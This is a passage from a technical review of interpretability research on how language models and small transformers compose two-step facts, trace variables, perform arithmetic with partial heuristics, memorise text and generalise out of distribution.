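The intermediate answer appeared before the final answer, as the two-step explanation predicts. In four of the six models, it appeared later on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right, though by at most three layers.

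If the intermediate answer "Texas" appears only at layer 12, the model cannot use a fact about its capital stored in layer 8, even though it would use that fact to complete "The capital of Texas is". An edit to an early layer can fail to reach the second step for the same reason.

To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues recorded a state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same token in an earlier layer. This "back-patching" lets the early layers use the intermediate answer. For 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token, the model then answered correctly with at least one pair of layers. This is an upper limit because they counted a question as repaired if any pair worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some repairs may be luck.

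The intermediate state may also represent a set of possible answers instead of a single name, as Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) found in the middle layers.

### Two thousand invented entities

Nobody can check every pairing in the training text of a large language model, so in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. They gave each of 2,000 entities 20 facts, such as who its wife is or when it was born, making 40,000 single facts in total. Chaining two facts gives a two-step fact. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" give the birth year of Barack's wife.

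The researchers trained the network on all the single facts, but built two-step training examples from only 95% of them, using only some of the possible combinations of those facts. They could then test the network on new questions that combined facts it had seen in other two-step examples, and on new questions that combined facts it had only seen alone.

In one run, the network had about 274,000 two-step examples, or 7.2 for each single fact in the 95%. After 14,000 training steps it had learned more than 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on the first kind of new question had never exceeded 9.2%. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and that accuracy became almost perfect, a late improvement known as grokking. Accuracy on the second kind of question was still zero after 2 million steps.

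Enlarging the network or the set of entities did not change this pattern. The ratio of two-step examples to single facts affected only how soon the network succeeded on the first kind of question. At 18 to 1, it reached 96.7% accuracy on those questions before it had finished learning the training data.

Using patching, Wang and colleagues found a circuit in the eight-layer network that works in two stages:

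1. The layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact. At layer 5, the state at the first relation ("wife") holds the intermediate answer ("Michelle"), and the state at the second relation ("born") still holds that relation.
2. The layers after that use these two states to look up the second fact and write the final answer.

The intermediate answer was readable at layer 5 throughout the long period of extra training. At the start, replacing the state there had very little effect on the final answer, but the effect grew greatly as the network improved. A probe alone would have found "Michelle" even early on, when the network was probably still giving memorised answers.

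The researchers explain the change by how much each solution has to store. A network that memorises everything must hold the 40,000 single facts and the 274,000 two-step ones, about 314,000 items. The two-stage circuit needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the solution that stores less, and they found that a stronger penalty made the network switch sooner.

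### One fact, two copies

The need for a second copy explains why the network failed on two-step questions whose second fact it had only seen alone. To answer a question about a single fact, the network uses the copy in its lower layers. To use the same fact as a second step, it needs a copy in its upper layers, and training encourages it to store one there only if some example uses the fact as a second step. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the network still formed the right intermediate answer on these questions, but it failed because the second fact was missing from its upper layers.

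The Texas example shows how this can make a fact available in one question and missing from another. "The mayor of the capital of Texas" uses the fact that Austin is the capital as its first step, so a copy in the early layers is enough. "The capital of the state containing Dallas" uses the same fact as its second step, after the network has found Texas. A network with only the early copy could answer the first question and fail the second. (An edit to only one copy would have the same result, which fits the finding that edits to early and late layers of GPT-J changed different steps.)

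Comparison questions need only one copy of each fact, because neither of the two lookups depends on the other's result. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and on comparisons between them, this time leaving 10% of the facts out of the comparisons. After long training, the network also compared entities correctly using the facts it had only seen alone. Patching showed that the lower layers look up both ages at the same time, each at its own entity's token, and the upper layers only compare the results.

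Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, also trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, but separated the two steps of composition more finely by testing all four combinations of facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in two-step examples | Appeared in two-step examples | Success |
| Seen only alone | Appeared in two-step examples | Success, but later in training |
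| Appeared in two-step examples | Seen only alone | Failure |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Failure |

So a fact that the network has seen only in isolation can serve as the first step of a two-step question but not as the second, as the two-copy explanation predicts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether different questions share the intermediate state. They replaced the network's layer 5 state for a two-step question with one from a different single fact whose answer matched the question's intermediate answer. In the Barack example, this would mean replacing the "Michelle" formed from "Barack's wife" with the "Michelle" formed from "Malia's mother". Early in training, the replacement usually stopped the network from giving the right final answer. As the network began to answer correctly despite the replacement, its accuracy on new questions also rose. The network had therefore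 come to represent an entity in the same way whichever fact led to it.

This is good evidence of a shared state, but the network still failed whenever the second fact had appeared only on its own. A shared intermediate state is useful only if the later layers can use it. When the network recalls a single fact, the answer has formed by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. The researchers found that a simple linear map could predict the final state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions.

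They then trained only the upper layers on the facts that the network had seen in isolation, presenting each entity and relation as an internal state instead of a word. Accuracy improved substantially on both failing combinations, although this extra training included no two-step examples. The network had lacked only the ability to use those facts when the entity and relation were given as internal states.

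### New facts in language models

Large language models show a similar pattern when they learn new facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asking them two-step questions. The models failed to combine two made-up facts, but could succeed when one of the facts was real and came from their original training. The two-copy explanation could account for this, because a model sees a real fact used in many ways in ordinary text and may store it in more than one place as a result. But the result does not show where either fact is stored.

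Storage cannot be the only difficulty, because models also struggle when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave newly trained models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for one person's birth year. Even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The transformers among them reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the advantage. These models had only general pretraining, so the result does not conflict with the successes of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are much more developed.

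### Giving the early layers a second chance

If the model writes "Texas" before answering, the word becomes part of its input. The early layers process it like any other word and can use their own copy of the fact about Texas's capital. This may partly explain why written reasoning helps. When Anthropic's researchers removed the word directions from Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

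Another approach is to run the same layers twice, so that both steps use the same stored facts. Wang and colleagues made the first four layers of their network share weights with the last four. The network then began to succeed on facts it had seen only alone, though much more slowly than on the others. Zhang and colleagues found that the same change let a network succeed on all four combinations.

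Repeating the layers is not always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on two separate sets of 500 invented entities. The models saw single facts about both sets but two-step examples about only one, and were then tested on two-step questions about the other. An ordinary transformer, a looped one and a third design never answered more than 1.2% of these questions correctly. Zhang and Chen attribute the looped model's failure to its second run receiving the intermediate answer as a hidden state rather than a word embedding. They limit this account to training data like theirs, with two or four two-step examples per single fact. A looped model can succeed with many more, as Wang and colleagues' did with 12.6 per single fact. The three designs also scored below 32% on new questions about the first set, so they had barely learned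 to combine facts.

Zhang and Chen's solution passes the intermediate answer to the second run in the same form as an input word. After the first run, their model averages the embeddings of all the words, weighted by the probability it predicts for each as the next word, and stores the result where the second run can read it. If the model predicts "Texas" with near certainty, the second run receives almost exactly the vector it would receive if the prompt contained "Texas". Trained only on the final answers, two of the three versions answered nearly all the questions about the second set.

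Language models, however, learn to predict every word, which interfered with learning two-step questions. In "Dallas's state's capital is Austin", the token after "state" has to predict "capital", but one version of the model needed its internal state at that token to represent "Texas". That version never succeeded when the researchers trained it on every word. When they removed this one target from the two-step examples, it reached a peak accuracy of 81–98%, but later lost most of it.

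The most stable version computed the intermediate answer in a separate stream that had no word to predict. When it was trained on every word, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average but then fell in most runs, and final accuracy ranged from 14% to 86%. During the decline, the model could still recall both facts separately but failed at the second step.

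## From memorised answers to general mechanisms

A network can form the right internal state and still fail on a new question. This happened in the transformers trained on invented facts whenever the second fact of a two-step question had appeared in training only on its own. A network can also answer every question correctly without any shared state, as a lookup table with an entry for each one does. Whether a shared state leads to success on new inputs is therefore a separate question from whether such success is evidence of a shared state. The answers to both depend on how new the inputs are.

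### How new is a new input?

Researchers call a test in-distribution if its inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, and out-of-distribution if they differ from the training inputs in some systematic way. Suppose a network learns to pronounce 100 of the 125 three-letter strings, chosen at random, and "bat" is not among them. Testing it on "bat" is in-distribution. The network was probably trained on "bad" or "bag", so it would pass if it had stored opening pairs of letters, such as "ba".

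If researchers instead withheld all five strings that begin with "ba", the test would be out-of-distribution. The reader that uses opening pairs would fail, but a reader like Syst, which has one rule per letter, would still succeed. Four-letter strings would be harder still, because even Syst has no rule for a fourth position.

### Tracing variables through a program

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) followed one network as it moved from guesswork to a fairly general method. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million weights from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines that each set a letter equal to a digit or another letter, and a final line that asks for one letter's value.

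A shorter program might read a = 3, b = a, c = 7, d = c. If the last line is a query for d, the network has to trace d to c and c to 7, ignoring the other two lines. The chains in the training programs had one to four links. The network went through three phases, as it did in five more runs from different random starting points.

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
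| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but not systematically the right one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly repeats the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | Follows the chain |

In the short program above, repeating the first digit gives 3 whichever letter the last line asks for, which is right for b but wrong for d. The shortcut worked more than half the time because long chains tended to start near the top of a program.

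To find out how the final network works, the researchers copied each program, changed the digit at the start of the relevant chain, and patched states from the copy's run into the original's. In the program b = 8, q = b, z = q, with a question about z, patching showed the digit first at the "8", then at the "b" in the second line, then at the "q" in the third, and finally at the question. These moves happened between about layers 6 and 10. One attention head took part in both the second and third moves, which suggests that the network represents the digit in much the same way at each step. In four-link programs, however, patches stopped having an effect after the second link, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker there.

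The researchers then looked for separate subspaces for digits and letters. Swapping 10 dimensions of the residual stream changed the digit as expected in 92% of cases, and swapping another 26 changed the letter in 87%. A network that represents letters and digits separately does not need an entry for each letter-digit pair. When the researchers left a tenth of these pairs out of training, the network did about as well as before.

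It also handled programs of 2 to 25 lines, as long as the answer was not on the first line. When it was, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. Patching showed that, for answers on the first line, the network still used the shortcut from the second phase, sending the digit straight to the end in an early layer. The shortcut worked only for programs of about the length the network had trained on.

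The network also remained accurate on chains of up to 13 links if the answer was not on the first two lines. The mechanism the patches revealed can't fully explain this. It starts in the middle of a 12-layer network and moves the digit about one link per layer, so it would run out of layers. The network may follow several links at once. The test may also be easier than it sounds, because a 13-link chain in a 16-line program leaves at most three other lines, and therefore few wrong digits to choose from.

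### Arithmetic from many partial rules

The program-tracing network did one task, and its designers chose the training data so that shortcuts would fail. Large language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four of them: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Its prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", had answers short enough to be a single token.

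In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to achieve most of the model's performance on each operation. Each of these neurons tends to respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer has a particular remainder. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern.

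Rules like these can pick out an answer together, though none does so alone. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, a rule that favours answers ending in 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178. A second rule that favours answers with a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 then leaves only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68.

To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on sums that did not fit it. Disabling neurons from several of the patterns that a sum fitted lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons for unrelated patterns.

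Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. Each heuristic is a common cause of the answers to many sums, but none is a common cause of them all. The model is causally systematic relative to "answers between 150 and 180", but the experiment doesn't show whether it is causally systematic relative to subtraction.

The sums that Llama got wrong fitted slightly more rules on average than the ones it got right, but the rules pushed less strongly toward the right answer. The researchers had expected errors to come from sums that too few rules covered. The rules appeared gradually during training. In Pythia, the neurons in the final set already accounted for about 79% of the rules' effect at earlier checkpoints, so this model showed no distinct phases like those of the program-tracing network. However, the researchers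 had no checkpoint with good arithmetic before step 23,000, so their data would not show any earlier phases.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a more unified account, in which language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add by combining angles. On a circle of size 10, the number 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees, where 4 is, so the circle gives the last digit of 14. In one model, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

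These accounts could describe the same process in different terms, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 may be reading an angle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such circular features matter, but think they are only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues changed Llama's answers about months using directions found on plain sums, which is evidence that Llama has a state for the total, however many rules contribute to it.

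In a 2026 follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether the same partial rules serve different kinds of prompt. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Accuracy varied widely with the form. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems.

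The researchers identified the neurons most important for each of the three forms and kept those common to all three. These neurons were enough for nearly normal performance on addition and subtraction, as long as the attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact. The researchers then took calculations that the model got right in one form but wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

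Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit for each form. The corrections are weaker evidence for this than they look, because many of these neurons directly raise the score of the right number, so copying their activity may simply give the failed run a finished answer. The experiment does show that the later stages of a failed run can still use the right activity if it is supplied. The fault then lies earlier, in whatever sets those neurons, which may well differ between forms.

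### One regularity stored in pieces

Partial rules may be a sensible way to do arithmetic, or a sign that training stores knowledge badly. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They hypothesise that ordinary training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce errors, tends to store one regularity in several disconnected pieces and mix those pieces with unrelated ones. They call the result a fractured entangled representation and compare it to badly written software with the same code copied into many files.

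Their main evidence comes from networks much smaller than language models. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position draws one picture. The researchers compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the site produced variations on them. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture.

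Because every input is a position, each neuron's activity can also be shown as a picture. Left–right symmetry appears in the early layers of the Picbreeder network and persists, but in the trained copy it appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth while keeping the face intact, but changing weights in the copy distorts the skull.

Testing the pictures cannot distinguish these networks, because the picture already shows the output for every possible input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two networks can match in every output and still respond differently to interventions.

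The comparison is an imperfect guide to ordinary training. Visitors to Picbreeder chose among variations at every step, which favours networks that still produce sensible pictures after small changes. The copy's training did not reward this and used only one picture. A language model trains on a vast range of text, where one state that serves many purposes may be much more useful.

Kumar and colleagues give behavioural examples from the language model GPT-3. In three out of three trials each, it correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but wrongly said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese make 10 animals. They take this as a sign of separate mechanisms for adding different things. Yet a shared mechanism could produce the same errors if it received the wrong numbers, as Naganna and colleagues' results suggest can happen. There is also evidence of reuse in a larger model, Claude 3.5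 Haiku, which used one feature for 6 + 9 in many different texts.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who co-wrote the original paper, also co-wrote two papers from November 2026 that develop the hypothesis. The first, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026), examines what happens when a network learns something new. Its simplest example is the function |x|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One network might multiply the whole sum by a single weight k, while another gives each half its own weight. Both compute |x| exactly when the weights are 1. We can then apply the revision test that separated Syst from List by training both networks on positive numbers only, with a target of 1.2|x|. Training changes k in the first network, which makes it correct for negative numbers too. In the second, it changes only the weight on the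 positive half, so the network still outputs |x| for negative numbers.

Lehman and Stanley trained networks back and forth between two slopes using only positive numbers, then checked the negative side. Networks built by hand around the symmetry preserved that side much better than networks trained from scratch. Picbreeder's picture networks showed a similar advantage. The advantage depended on the new task fitting the network's existing structure, and a large enough change in slope could break even the hand-built networks.

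*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) connects the hypothesis to generalisation more directly. The researchers train a second network to compress the first network's activations, and reward the first network for activations that are easy to compress, on the theory that regular patterns compress well. They test this on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 possible answers. Transformers usually show grokking on this task, as the networks trained on invented facts did.

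With weight decay alone, one typical run fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve the unseen problems. Adding the reward for compressible activations cut the steps needed to generalise by a factor of about 12 in the median run. This is good evidence that encouraging regular activations can speed up generalisation on this task. However, the step count excludes the work of training the second network, and the task is far simpler than anything a language model does.

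### Predicting mistakes from the inside

If shared states help a model to handle new inputs, researchers should be able to predict its mistakes by checking whether it has formed the usual state. Huang and colleagues tested this in 2025 on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

- choosing the right name in the indirect-object task;
- judging whether a price lies within a range, the task from the Alpaca study;
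- naming the country that a city is in;
- answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects;
- following an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter.

For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier work and used DAS on questions of a familiar form to find the subspace for its key variable. They then changed something that should not affect the answer, such as the currency, language or wording, and the model's accuracy fell by 1 to 27 points. "Out-of-distribution" here means different from the questions used to find the subspace, because it is hard to check whether a question differs from everything in Llama's training text.

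Their more successful method, counterfactual simulation, tests the state from a new question in old ones. Suppose the model answers an unusually worded question by saying that Lyon is in France. The researchers copy the contents of the country subspace from that run into ten runs on familiar questions about other cities, all of which the model had answered correctly. If nine of the ten answers change to "France", the new question scores 0.9. If only three do, it scores 0.3, which suggests that the model reached "France" by an unusual route.

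In general, let V be the value of the state taken from the new question and B everything else in a familiar run. The aim is to estimate how reliably V leads to the model's answer Y, whatever the rest of the run contains:

P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B)

With k familiar runs, the simplest estimate is

score = (number of runs that give the predicted answer after the swap) / k

The method never uses the correct answer to the new question. It needs k extra runs for each question, so the researchers also tried value probing, which takes less computation. Value probing trains a classifier to predict the variable's value from the subspace, and treats the model's answer as doubtful when the classifier's confidence is low.

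They measured both methods by AUC-ROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5.

The table compares counterfactual simulation with two older approaches in six of the ten altered settings. The first older approach uses the probability that the model gives to its own answer. The second uses a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones based on the activation at the last token of the prompt. Where the researchers tried several versions of a method, the table gives the best figure.

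| What changed | Model's confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names written in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Price in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Example cities from one country only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Extra multiple-choice option claiming that A is correct | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter question reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
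| Longer Harry Potter passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier baselines. Value probing was competitive only occasionally. The advantage of simulation was much smaller on familiar questions, where a probe at the last token sometimes did better, and it grew as questions became less familiar. In the cities task, the model was 89% accurate when the example cities came from Vietnam but only 72% accurate when they came from Suriname. The AUC-ROC of the best confidence score fell from 0.93 for Vietnam to 0.74 for Suriname, while that of simulation stayed at 0.93.

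This is the clearest evidence that knowing a model's internal mechanism helps predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show that a shared state makes the model succeed. The method ranks answers by how likely they are to be right, in test sets where half the answers are wrong, and doesn't predict how often the model will be right overall. It also can't detect a mistake the model makes through its usual mechanism. If the model forms a clear state for Germany when asked about Lyon, that state will change all ten familiar answers to "Germany", and the wrong answer will get a perfect score.

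The results also depend on the quality of the proposed algorithm. Simulation did little better than confidence on multiple-choice questions, where the algorithm covers only choosing a letter and leaves out the law or algebra needed to find the answer. Subspaces with a higher IIA generally predicted mistakes better, but some in early layers had a high IIA and predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early states easily whether or not it answers correctly.

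### Recitation that uses general abilities

Memorisation and general mechanisms can also contribute to the same output, most clearly when a model recites a passage word for word. To study this, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training Pythia models from saved checkpoints. They made two copies of each model and inserted a few recent texts, repeated at intervals, into the training data of only one copy.

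More capable models memorised more, which would be surprising if recitation relied on a separate store. Checkpoints from later in training memorised longer passages, and a larger model memorised more after 20 repetitions than a smaller one did after 40. Passages with their words shuffled were usually harder to memorise than the originals. After one exposure, the largest model could recite about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage in the most favourable condition, but only about 5 of a shuffled one.

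The researchers then had a model recite a passage and replaced the state at one of the prompt's tokens with the state from random text. Only some of the recited words changed. The unchanged words do not depend on the stored passage in the same way, and the researchers attribute them to ordinary prediction. For example, a model needs no memory of a particular document to produce "America" after "the United States of". The states that triggered recitation were spread over several tokens and seemed to represent meaning more than exact wording. The researchers also found that methods for making a model forget a passage often failed to remove it and damaged the model's other abilities, as we would expect if recitation and those abilities use some of the same mechanisms.

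Memorised material can also become more general later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), language models memorised facts as pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, then trained on a small number of ordinary phrasings. This training let them use the memorised facts to answer questions in ordinary language.

### From mechanism to generalisation and back

A model may generalise on a task without learning a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for it, and may learn such a mechanism without generalising. Huang and colleagues describe a common assumption that the two always occur together.

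A network with a general mechanism may still fail on a new input if that input doesn't activate the mechanism, or if something else determines the answer first. The program-tracing network could follow chains in programs longer than any it had trained on, but it gave wrong answers in those programs when the digit was on the first line, because it used its old shortcut instead. Predicting generalisation therefore requires evidence of when the network uses a mechanism, as well as evidence that the mechanism exists. Counterfactual simulation has an advantage here because it checks the run on the new input itself.

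Generalisation doesn't establish which mechanism produced the answers, because many mechanisms fit any finite set of successes. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, make this point with an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke made about people in 1982. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both addition and "quus", an invented operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 plus 57, a person who means addition should say 125, and one who means quus should say 5. Testing more numbers doesn't settle which operation they mean, because another version of quus departs from addition just beyond the largest number tested.

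Barman and colleagues found that models trained on sums up to a certain length were almost always right within that length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer sums. They also examined six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range over which the models succeeded, some considerably, but accuracy still collapsed beyond that range. They therefore argue that passing a finite out-of-distribution test is not enough to show that a model has learned a rule.

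Interventions can add to the evidence. A network that computes quus needs something inside it that responds to whether a number has reached 57, and researchers could look for it by patching in states from larger numbers. If the network adds 12 and 30 correctly but answers 5 when they patch in a state that marks one number as large, they have found the exception without asking it for a large sum. If they find nothing, the network may still have an exception they did not think to test, since they can run only finitely many interventions, just as they can check only finitely many sums.
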